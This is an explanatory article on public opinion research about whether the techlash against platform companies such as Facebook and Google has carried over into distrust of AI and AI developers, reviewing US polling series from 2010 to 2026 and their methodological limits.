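# Distrust of large technology platforms and public attitudes toward artificial intelligence

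## What does it mean for distrust of technology companies to spill over to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an everyday product in late 2022 and 2023, when chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public. By then many people had used Facebook, Google or TikTok for years and had come to distrust the companies behind them. Public and political opinion began to turn against large technology companies in about 2017, a shift called the techlash. Some pollsters, executives and scholars think this older distrust now affects how people see AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

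An early version of the claim that distrust of technology companies spills over to AI came from Grinnell College (2023), which polled 1,006 US adults by telephone in October 2023. Asked how new AI technologies would affect their lives, 46% expected a negative impact, 25% a positive one and 24% no real impact. In the same poll, 61% said that "technology companies and platforms such as Google, Apple, and Facebook" had too much influence on their lives. Karla Erickson, a sociologist at the college, concluded in its announcement that the techlash "applies to people's attitudes toward new AI advances as well as existing technologies". That reasoning deserves scrutiny because it infers a link between the two attitudes from two unfavourable results in one poll.

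Two large groups in a sample don't necessarily contain the same people. In this sample, 61% hold one opinion and 46% hold the other, so anywhere from 7% to 46% could hold both. If the opinions were unrelated, about 28% would hold both. The tables Grinnell College published break down each answer by characteristics such as age, sex and party, but not by the other answer, so they don't show the actual overlap.

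The breakdowns they do contain give mixed evidence of a spillover. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the companies had too much influence (65% to 57%) and to expect harm from AI (48% to 42%). That fits a spillover, though gaps of that size in samples of a few hundred could owe much to chance. The age differences do not fit. Of respondents under 35, 78% thought the companies had too much influence, against 51% of those 55 and over, yet the young were the most hopeful about AI, with 36% expecting a positive impact, against 22% of the older group. Men and women held almost the same views of the companies, but 52% of women expected harm from AI, against 40% of men. These results don't refute Erickson, because the under-35s who resent Google may still be the ones who fear AI, and averages for whole groups can't show whether they are.

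### Trust, distrust and spillover

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. It differs from behaviour, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still think badly of it.

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something because one expects competence, honesty and good will. This definition comes from research on working relationships, which *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) reviews. That research often describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Distrust is a definite expectation of harm, deceit or indifference, not just a lack of trust. For example, a person who has never heard of the AI company Anthropic neither trusts nor distrusts it.

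Spillover occurs when a change in attitude toward one thing causes a change in attitude toward another. Suppose a woman decides that Facebook's feed is designed for engagement, meaning that its makers built it to maximise the time and attention users give it, whether or not that serves them. She then tries a chatbot, finds it flattering, and suspects the same motive. Her distrust of Facebook has spilled over to AI. Her neighbour also distrusts Facebook and AI, along with banks, Congress and newspapers. He has general distrust, a tendency to distrust institutions of every kind, which can make distrust of Facebook and distrust of AI rise together without either causing the other. A simple poll about Facebook and AI would get the same answers from both people.

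Some philosophers deny that anyone can really trust or distrust an artefact, because a car that breaks down has not betrayed its driver. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) discuss that view in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* and give the example of a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate a customer's risk of future illness and raises her premium accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the system, but she may still have good reason to distrust it, since the insurer makes money when the estimate is too high. Better software would not remove that reason. A pollster who asked her about "AI" would record distrust of AI, even though she mostly distrusts the company.

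### Four objects of opinion

People can hold separate opinions of at least four things here:

- the technology sector in general, including makers of phones, chips and office software;
- social media platforms, such as Facebook, TikTok and X;
- AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models or chatbots, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google;
- AI itself, whoever makes it.

A platform company is a large firm whose main product is an online service that connects users, content and advertisers. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, are platform companies that also develop AI, which is one reason distrust of platform companies is hard to separate from distrust of AI.

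Poll questions further blur the distinction between the technology sector as a whole and the large platforms. Grinnell's wording combined the two in one phrase and included Apple, which mainly sells devices. The question also measured influence rather than trust, which are different, since someone may feel that their phone takes up their evenings and still trust Apple completely.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes another example, from research on "techno-skepticism". In 2023, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues scored people on their agreement with a set of statements, including "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and one that new technology has more to do with profit than with improving anyone's life. The score strongly predicted people's support for uses of AI. But the statement about profit is mostly a judgement of companies, while the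 one about discomfort concerns the technology, and nobody can tell from the combined score which of them predicted support. AI is also a new technology, so the score partly measures the attitude it is used to predict.

Other survey questions ask about businesses that use AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a Bentley University and Gallup survey, only 27% of US adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Those businesses could be supermarkets or banks, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion of OpenAI. As Gallup (2026) presents it, the same survey separates views of AI's overall impact from views of how businesses use it, and a test of spillover needs that separation.

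Trust in AI is worth separating from trust in the companies that develop it, because the two rest on different grounds. Palm and colleagues cite a distinction that Yang and colleagues drew in 2023: people trust a technology when they find it useful and effective, and trust the institutions developing it when they approve of those institutions' intentions and values. Platform companies' record bears directly on whether people approve of developers' intentions and values, but much less on whether a chatbot is useful and effective.

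### What a survey question can and cannot measure

In *Trust and distrust*, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed that trust and distrust can exist together in one relationship, whereas many questionnaires treat them as opposite ends of a single scale. They put each on its own scale, from low to high. Low trust involves hesitation and a lack of hope, while high distrust involves fear and watchfulness. Political journalists in Italy show both trust and distrust when they cultivate politicians as sources and depend on them, but check everything they say. Lewicki and colleagues therefore think "to do what?" is the proper reply when someone asks whether you trust a person.

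Trust and distrust of AI can be measured separately. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used one set of statements for trust, such as "AI generally produces correct results", and another for distrust, such as "AI sometimes deceives people". A person could reasonably agree with both of these statements.

There is decent but inconclusive statistical evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot or a self-driving car behaving well or badly, then had them fill in a standard twelve-item questionnaire designed to yield one score. The answers fit two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust, better than one, and the distrust answers were more closely associated with bad feelings such as fear. Still, the two scores had a correlation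 of −0.67 (where −1 would make them perfect opposites), so people high on one were usually low on the other. The two-cluster model also fit the data poorly in three of the four video scenarios. Negatively worded items often cluster simply because of their wording, and Scharowski and colleagues say their design cannot settle whether trust and distrust are separate.

Polls that ask a single question about trust make spillover hard to identify. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a paper on AI agents that fill in online surveys, used an item running from 0, "I have no trust at all", to 10, "I have absolute trust". Someone who answers 0 may have had bad experiences or may never have thought about AI, and only in the first case could distrust have carried over from Facebook.

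A single survey question also merges the reasons for trust. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), respondents rated an AI system on eleven statements. They barely distinguished its honesty from its good will (the two correlated at 0.97) but judged its competence separately. Most people who distrust Facebook presumably believe that its software works but are suspicious of its purpose. If so, spillover should lower AI's ratings for honesty and good will and leave its competence ratings mostly unchanged, and a single question such as "Do you trust AI?" would obscure the drop by combining all three.

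Answer options also affect the results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 42% expect AI to have negative effects on the United States over the next decade and 17% expect positive ones. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority called AI's impact on society today mixed, which left 35% calling it negative and 10% positive. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" when they can. Single questions still track change over time and compare groups quite well when repeated in the same words, but they are poor evidence of why people answered as they did.

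Survey results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, pollsters select people at random, as Grinnell did with phone numbers, which lets them calculate a margin of error (3.1 points in Grinnell's case). Many online panels instead consist of volunteers, whom researchers match to the census on traits such as age and education, as Palm and colleagues did with their 1,330 respondents. Matching cannot correct for whatever made people sign up, which may well include comfort with technology.

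### Four tests of the claim

If distrust of platforms spills over to AI, people who distrust platforms should distrust AI more than others do, even after adjusting for general distrust. To test this, an analyst compares people with similar trust in government and in their fellow citizens, and checks whether those who distrust platforms still think worse of AI. This requires a survey with the right questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came close, with separate seven-point ratings of confidence in government, the United Nations and technology companies, and a question on trust in other people. If general distrust is measured crudely, the adjustment removes only part of its effect, and the spillover looks too big. But if the backlash against technology companies also made people distrust institutions in general, the adjustment removes part of the spillover itself.

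If people hold a firm's own record against its AI, they should also trust a firm with AI less if it has a social media past. They should trust Meta less than Anthropic, for example. Nearly everyone knows Meta, but many people have no opinion of Anthropic, so a fair comparison includes only respondents who know both. Even among them, equal trust in the two firms would count against this idea but would not rule out spillover, because distrust that had spread across the whole sector would lower trust in both.

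Another test of spillover is whether people lost trust in platforms before they lost trust in AI. The techlash began about five years before ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because many other things that might have made people gloomy about new technology began then too. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would provide better evidence by showing whether those who turned against platforms later turned against AI. It could also show whether attitudes toward AI affect trust in platforms, which is plausible now that Google and Meta have put AI into products people already used.

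The remaining test is an experiment. If distrust spills over, making people think of platforms should change their view of AI. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different wordings or information, so they can attribute differences in the answers to what each group saw. The Grinnell College poll included one on school libraries. Half the sample heard a sentence about teachers' support for a wide range of books before saying whether middle school libraries should stock books on topics such as sexual orientation. Overall agreement hardly moved (51% without the sentence, 52% with it), but strong agreement rose from 27% to 38%.

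Researchers could do the same with a reminder of Facebook's record before a question about AI. Grinnell's questionnaire asked about AI before the companies, so it gave no such reminder. If the reminder changed people's answers, that would show that thinking about platforms can change opinions of AI, though not how often this happens outside a survey. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because a reminder would add nothing for people who already think of Facebook whenever they hear about AI.

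## How did the large platform companies lose public trust?

In 2010, Americans rated technology companies about as highly as any institution. Allen (2010), in *United We Stand … on Technology*, described a Pew survey in which technology companies ranked level with small businesses and ahead of churches, while banks, large corporations and labour unions scored far lower. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. Under-30s were the most positive, with 80% saying the companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country, but even among people aged 65 and over, 52% agreed.

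By 2015, 71% of all adults called tech companies' effect positive and 17% called it negative. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* reports that 50% called it positive and 33% negative in July 2019. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 140* (2024) lists the results up to January 2024. The last column below excludes everyone who chose neither answer.

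| Date | Method | Positive | Negative | Positive, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Phone | 68% | 18% | 79% |
| February 2012 | Phone | 70% | 18% | 80% |
| September–October 2015 | Phone | 71% | 17% | 81% |
| July 2019 | Phone | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| July–August 2019 | Online | 58% | 40% | 59% |
| July 2021 | Online | 52% | 46% | 53% |
| October 2022 | Online | 49% | 47% | 51% |
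| January 2024 | Online | 53% | 44% | 55% |

Pew moved this question from phone to online in 2019, and the raw percentages from before and after the move aren't comparable. On the phone, people could volunteer that the effect was mixed, and 13% did so in July 2019. The online form offered only two answers, which raised the share choosing each. Comparing the 71% of 2015 with the 53% of 2024 therefore understates the fall. The last column mostly avoids this problem. The raw positive shares in the two surveys from the summer of 2019 differ by eight points, but the figures in the last column differ by only one.

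On that reading, most of the damage came between 2015 and 2019. A smaller decline followed, and views were at their lowest in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They improved a little in the year after the release. Pew didn't ask the question between 2015 and 2019, so we can't tell from its data exactly when in that period the fall began. Gallup/Knight's *Techlash?*, which used a different question, found a similar drop over the same years, with positive views of the internet industry falling from 60% to 43%.

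Whether people turned against technology companies in particular or against institutions in general seems to differ between the two periods. From 2015 to July 2019, general distrust can't account for much of the fall in technology companies' ratings. Their positive rating in Pew's surveys fell 21 points, with similar drops in both parties, while the rating for colleges fell 13 points, churches nine, and large corporations and banks one each.

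Between 2019 and October 2022, the share of Americans with positive views fell nine points for both technology companies and banks, and 11 points for large corporations. Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022) traces the change mainly to Republicans, whose positive views of technology companies fell from 58% to 40%, of banks from 63% to 38% and of large corporations from 54% to 26%. Democrats' positive views of technology companies stayed at 58%. A broader Republican turn against big business fits these declines better than Facebook's and Twitter's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, which probably annoyed many Republicans but would hardly have lowered their opinion of banks. That turn has partly reversed. By January 2024, 49% of Republicans viewed technology companies positively, according to Pew Research Center's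 *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024).

### Confidence in Amazon, Facebook and Google

Pew's question lets respondents decide which companies to consider, while the American Institutional Confidence Poll named three. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes the poll's design. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 5,400 people in June and July 2018, including an extra 800 Black, 800 Latino and 800 Asian Americans. Between July and October 2021, it reinterviewed 2,370 of them and added 1,700 new respondents. Respondents rated their confidence in a long list of institutions from 1 (low) to 4 (high).

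Average confidence fell for every institution included in both survey waves, and it fell most for Facebook, Amazon and Google, by 13% to 18%. These percentages measure the drop in the average score, not the share of people who lost confidence. For example, a drop from 3.0 to 2.5 on a four-point scale would be about 17%.

Amazon and Google were the second and fourth most trusted institutions in 2018, so they had more trust to lose than Facebook, which was already third from the bottom. Facebook still lost the largest share of its score, and in 2021 it ranked last among the institutions included in both waves. Twitter, which the researchers added in 2021, scored even lower.

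The timing makes it hard to blame the loss of trust on a single scandal. The first survey wave came just after the worst of Facebook's bad publicity in 2018, and the researchers expected trust to have already hit a low by then. They also expected the pandemic to help companies that delivered groceries and information to people stuck at home. Instead, people came to rely more on these services while their confidence in the companies fell.

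Confidence in the three companies fell in every age, racial, gender, education and party group the researchers examined. It fell most among the youngest fifth of the sample, even though young adults had thought highly of the industry in 2010. Republicans' confidence fell over 50% further than Democrats'. White and Asian respondents lost more confidence than Black and Hispanic respondents, while men and women lost about the same amount.

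In 2018 the researchers also asked whether technology would make people's own lives and American society better or worse over the next ten years. Among people who began with equal confidence in the companies, those who were pessimistic about technology had less confidence in the companies in 2021. This suggests that distrust can spread from a technology to the companies behind it, while most accounts of AI assume it spreads the other way. The result isn't proof, since the pessimists may have differed in other ways, but anyone interpreting a later study that finds the two attitudes together would have to account for it.

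Brookings ended by warning the makers of ChatGPT that the public's goodwill toward free new products is temporary, and that it might not last as long for them as it did for Facebook. The poll can't test this, because its second wave ended a year before ChatGPT came out.

### What people hold against the platforms

Social media has a far worse reputation than the technology sector as a whole. In February 2024, 64% of US adults thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, and 10% thought it had a mostly positive one (Anderson 2024, *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies*). Excluding the quarter or so who said "neither", 14% were positive about social media. The equivalent figure for technology companies a month earlier was 55%. Many people therefore still view "tech" favorably, presumably because of phones, laptops and software. Using Pew's series on technology companies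 to measure distrust of platforms will underestimate that distrust.

The handling of personal data is one of the older grievances. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Only about 270,000 people had installed the personality-quiz app that collected it. Facebook's rules at the time let an app gather information about its users' friends too, so most of the people affected had never seen the quiz. Facebook had learned of the transfer in 2015 but had not told the people affected. That silence was arguably a stronger reason to distrust the company than the loose rule, which might have been a mistake.

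A few months later, *How Data Privacy Blunders and Conspiracy Theories Helped Fuel the ‘Techlash’* (Vanian, 2018) reported a survey of nearly 3,000 people by SurveyMonkey and *Fortune*, in which 67% distrusted Facebook, 56% Google and 41% Apple, while 77% trusted their bank. Yet in Pew's phone survey a year later, only 39% said banks had a positive effect on the country. The two results are compatible, because people can trust a bank to keep their account details safe and still think that banks do the country no good.

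Political complaints are just as common, but people on opposite sides make conflicting ones, so two people who give a pollster the same answer about Facebook may want opposite things from it. Anderson found that 71% of Republicans thought major technology companies favoured liberal views over conservative ones. Among Democrats, half thought the companies treated both sides equally, and the share who saw a conservative bias had risen from 16% in 2018 to 25%. In both parties, most people (93% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats) thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views the companies disliked.

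There is more agreement that the companies are too powerful. In Anderson's survey, 78% said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, up from 72% in 2020, and Democrats accounted for most of the increase. Newer figures need more care. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans said Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much power, but the poll came from the Little Tech Association, whose members include smaller firms such as Yelp and Proton. The meaning of "Big Tech" has also changed. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), describing another poll co-sponsored by an advocacy group, listed OpenAI alongside Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. People who say they resent Big Tech in 2026 may partly mean AI developers, so such polls are poor evidence about an older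 distrust of platforms.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Many critics think these complaints all stem from designing platforms for engagement. Early social media feeds mostly showed posts in the order people wrote them. A modern feed ranks them, roughly as follows.

1. When a user opens the app, the system gathers the posts it could show, often hundreds or thousands of them. They come from friends, from pages the user follows and, increasingly, from strangers.
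2. For each post, a statistical model estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The model learns from what this user and millions of others did before.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. The user sees the highest-scoring posts first. The system records what the user does next and uses it to improve the next set of predictions.

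Suppose a company ranks posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from you and a 1% chance of getting a comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An infuriating claim about immigration has only a 5% chance of a like but a 6% chance of a comment, because you may want to argue with it. It scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and goes to the top. This happens because the company counts a comment as worth ten likes, even though nobody there decided to make you angry.

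Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made this argument about YouTube at the 2018 conference that Vanian covered. He said YouTube's recommendation system promoted conspiracy videos because they kept people watching, though the company's leaders did not intend to spread them. He also gave the example of teenagers who look for diet videos and are recommended videos about anorexia. These are a critic's examples and don't show how often such recommendations occur.

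Advertising gives companies a reason to build feeds like this. Facebook and YouTube are free for most users and earn most of their money by selling advertisers space between the posts and videos. An invented service with 100 million daily users, each seeing one advert a minute, could show 300 million more adverts a day if a change to the ranking kept users for 33 minutes a day instead of 30. At half a cent each, those adverts would bring in about $550 million a year. The extra activity also reveals more about each user, which helps the company charge more for later adverts. Companies test such changes on random groups of users and can see within days whether a version lengthens visits. Harm to sleep or mood takes longer to appear and is much harder to measure.

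Engagement is still some guide to what people want, because people tend to spend time on things they enjoy. A company that focuses only on short-term engagement may also lose users in the long term, and platforms have at times demoted clickbait for that reason. The incentive to prolong visits also depends on advertising. A firm funded by subscriptions would gain much less from longer visits, which complicates the comparison with chatbots.

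### Why would a popular service get worse?

Facebook and Google already relied on advertising in 2010, when the public still admired the industry, so the business model alone doesn't explain when trust fell. In 2022 the writer Cory Doctorow proposed an explanation he called "enshittification". In his account, a platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until their friends have joined and it is hard to leave. It then makes the service worse for them to please business customers such as advertisers, publishers and sellers. Once those businesses also depend on the platform, it worsens their terms too and keeps the gains for its shareholders.

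Facebook is one of Cory Doctorow's main examples of a platform that got worse. It drew people in with posts from their friends, then filled the feed with adverts and publishers' articles, and later made publishers pay to reach readers who had already chosen to follow them. Doctorow thinks this happened because weak competition and weak regulation removed the restraints on executives, not because executives became greedier.

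In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman cites Pew's series to argue that technology companies had lost the public's trust before AI arrived. He blames the harm done by social media and the enshittification of the companies' products. The first claim is broadly right, though he stops at 2022, the lowest point in the series, when 49% of people were still positive.

Krugman's explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest. If worse products were driving opinion, Democrats and Republicans should both have soured on technology companies, since they use the same products. Both did between 2015 and 2019, but after 2019 Democrats' opinion of technology companies in Pew's surveys didn't change. Democrats did lose some confidence in Amazon, Facebook and Google between 2018 and 2021, so worse products may have lowered their opinion of those firms without lowering their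 opinion of the sector. But none of these surveys included a question about whether the products had got worse, and Krugman offers no poll that did.

### Young users and the courts

By 2026, juries were deciding disputes over platform design. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube in a case about a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that the verdict came a day after another verdict, in New Mexico. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* put the Los Angeles award at $6 million, a trivial sum for either company.

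The grounds for the verdict mattered more than the money. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers in such cases target the design of the service. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) described the companies as liable for designing their services to be addictive. Meta appealed in July. According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury had concluded that Meta built its services to get young people hooked and didn't care how this affected them, the kind of indifference that people who distrust a company expect from it.

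The verdict came too late to have caused the decline in Pew's series, and one woman's case can't show how social media affects teenagers on average, which researchers still dispute. Even so, Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (2026) found that nearly six in ten adults would bar under-16s from social media, with about half or more in favour in every age group. In Pew's *Political Typology Survey* (2026), conducted in late 2025, 59% thought it bad for society that more people were getting their news from social media, while 12% thought it good.

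### Using services one distrusts

People judge social media's effect on their own lives much less harshly than its effect on the country. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked American adults in February and March 2026 how various technologies had affected their own lives. For social media, 35% said positively and 30% negatively, a much worse rating than smartphones received (65% positive). Many seem to think that social media harms other people more than it harms them, or that it does harm through politics rather than in their personal lives.

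This helps to explain why companies with such poor reputations keep their users. Lock-in is another part of the explanation. A mother who distrusts Facebook may still check it every day because the football club posts its fixtures there, and she can't move the club by herself. She depends on Facebook without expecting honesty or good will from it. Heavy use doesn't seem to reduce confidence in the companies. In the confidence poll, people who used social media occasionally or heavily were more likely than others to report improved confidence, perhaps because those who had lost faith were already using it less.

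Users do sometimes leave a platform. Brookings cited Twitter, which lost millions of users and many long-standing advertisers in the months after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and began to change how it verified accounts.

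## How has opinion of AI and its makers changed since 2021?

Pew Research Center first asked Americans in November 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Most of the fall in technology companies' ratings had already happened by then. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the six results so far.

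| Date | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose from 37% in the first survey to 52% in the last, but not steadily. It barely changed in the first year, jumped 14 points in the next eight months or so, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the jump came during the chatbot's first months in public use. As concern rose, the "equally" share fell ten points and the excited share fell five.

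Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but this can't account for the jump because Pew had dropped that wording by December 2022. The 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which may have sounded harmless.

In a second series, from Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell, by contrast, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In the May 2026 survey, only 9% thought AI did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each.

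The same survey includes the question "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). The share answering "some" or "a lot" was 31% in 2025, ten points higher than in 2023 (Gallup, 2025), but slipped to 27% in 2026. Trust in businesses' use of AI thus kept more than half of its earlier improvement, while opinion of AI's harm lost nearly all of its own.

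In the announcement of the Bentley-Gallup (2024) survey, Gallup's Stephanie Marken linked a drop in concern about harm to growing familiarity with AI. The 2026 results count against that explanation, because adults had become more negative even though the share calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% in 2024 to 70%.

Pew's series does not show the improvement and reversal seen in Gallup's. The two questions may measure different things, since someone can think AI has done equal amounts of harm and good so far and still dread having more of it. Gallup's data suggest a sharp turn against AI in 2026, while Pew's suggest another flat year, with a two-point rise that is within sampling error. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026), a compilation of polls up to May, concludes that every available measure points to a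 "collapse of public opinion". That fits some polls on data centres, such as surveys by the polling firm Change Research in which support for building them locally fell from 51% to about 25% in a year. It does not fit the responses to Pew's question, which have hardly changed since 2023.

### How much depends on the wording

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys from 2026 to see how much such results depend on the question asked. More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the margin varied widely. The table below covers the same five polls, though its Annenberg figures come from an earlier wave than the one Roser used, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

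| Poll | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neither | Positive, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% | 19% |
| Annenberg | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% | 29% |
| Pew | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 38% | 15% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% | 38% |
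| Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% | 42% |

Quoted alone, Pew's ratio of more than five to one can make it seem that Americans loathe AI, while the Ipsos poll, which ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October, can make the country seem divided.

Leaving out the people in the middle brought Pew's phone and online results on technology companies into line, but it leaves a large gap between these polls. In the three polls where many people chose neither side, 15% to 29% of the rest were positive, compared with about 40% in the two polls where nearly everyone took a side. Perhaps mild optimists are more likely than mild pessimists to choose a middle answer when they can. This is only a guess, because the questions also differ in other ways, but it's a good reason not to assume that the people in the middle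 would split like everyone else.

A change in a poll's answer options can also look like a change of opinion. In August 2025, 32% of respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expected AI's effects on society to be "very" or "somewhat" positive. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that only 16% expected "entirely" or "mostly" positive effects, while 47% expected negative ones. These two polls can't show how much opinion changed, because a person who expects somewhat positive effects may not expect mostly positive ones, and the second poll offered "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose.

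Similar questions can give very steady results over time. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% told AP-NORC in October that it was developing "too fast".

### Trust in the makers of AI

Polls about the companies behind AI are newer and more scattered. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), a summary of polls published in June, cites a CNN poll on how much Americans trust AI developers to act in their users' interests. In that poll, 69% of respondents answered "a little" or "not at all". Like other single questions about trust, this one doesn't separate distrust from caution or unfamiliarity.

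In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) stated in its headline that people trust AI's makers even less than AI, citing surveys in Europe and the United States. To establish that, a pollster would need to ask the same people about both, in the same words. CNN's 69% is higher than Pew's 52%, but the two figures can't be compared because one question is about trust and the other is about worry.

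Gallup's figures allow a somewhat better comparison, though they cover businesses of every kind. In May 2026, 41% of adults trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, while 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly (Gallup, 2026). Many people who trust businesses in general seem not to trust them with AI.

In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), respondents gave net positive trust only to themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5). Every other entity on the list, including news organisations and AI companies, had a negative score, and AI companies did not score lowest. This pattern is consistent with general distrust.

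Some pollsters ask about executives instead. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from November, asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. Respondents could have been thinking of OpenAI's Sam Altman or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whom the public rates differently. Alberto cites a June 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, in which Altman's net favourability among voters was −16 and Zuckerberg's was −41. In a later round they scored −36 and −59. Altman's score may be better partly because many people had no opinion of him, which tends to keep a net score close to zero.

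### Rising use and falling approval

Americans have taken up AI quickly despite these opinions. By February 2026, 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one daily. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes that the 2024 question went only to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so the comparison isn't exact. The effect is probably small, since people who had never heard of chatbots are unlikely to have knowingly used one.

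In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 56% had used an AI service such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the previous few months. But 46% had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones, which made it slightly less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement and slightly more popular than the Democratic Party. Dislike of AI was milder than dislike of the immigration agency, with 22% of voters feeling very negative about AI and 47% feeling very negative about the agency.

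In the same poll, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. At least 13% of voters must therefore have used AI recently despite thinking its risks were greater, and the true figure is probably much higher. NBC's numbers are less useful as evidence that use is rising. Reported use was 53% in August 2025, 48% in December and 56% in March, but the first two figures come from CNBC surveys of all adults, not just registered voters.

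People who use AI tend to view it more favourably than those who don't. In YouGov's March poll, 62% of those who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of the public as a whole. Experience may reassure users, or people who like AI may be more willing to try it. If experience does reassure people, something else must have offset that effect, because Pew found no fall in concern between 2024 and 2026 while the number of users grew by about half.

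People can also find AI useful and still think it is bad for society. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally. Americans judge social media in a similar way, and many keep using it. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people trust the companies that make them. Some people may have little choice about using chatbots, since 38% of chatbot users in Pew's February survey used them for work tasks.

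### Did distrust of platforms come first?

The order of events fits the idea that distrust of platforms spilled over to AI. Most of the fall in Pew's ratings of technology companies came before 2020, and the ratings were lowest in October 2022. Concern about AI was still at 38% in December 2022 and rose only in 2023.

The techlash came before the 2023 surge in worry about AI, so the surge did not cause it. The order is only weak evidence that the techlash caused the worry, partly because Pew first asked its question about AI in 2021. Suppose that 20% of Americans would have said they were mainly concerned in 2015, and that the figure rose to 37% by 2021 as people turned against Facebook. The techlash could then have greatly increased worry about AI before Pew began to measure it. But if the figure had been 37% all along, most of the techlash would have happened without making the public more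 worried about AI.

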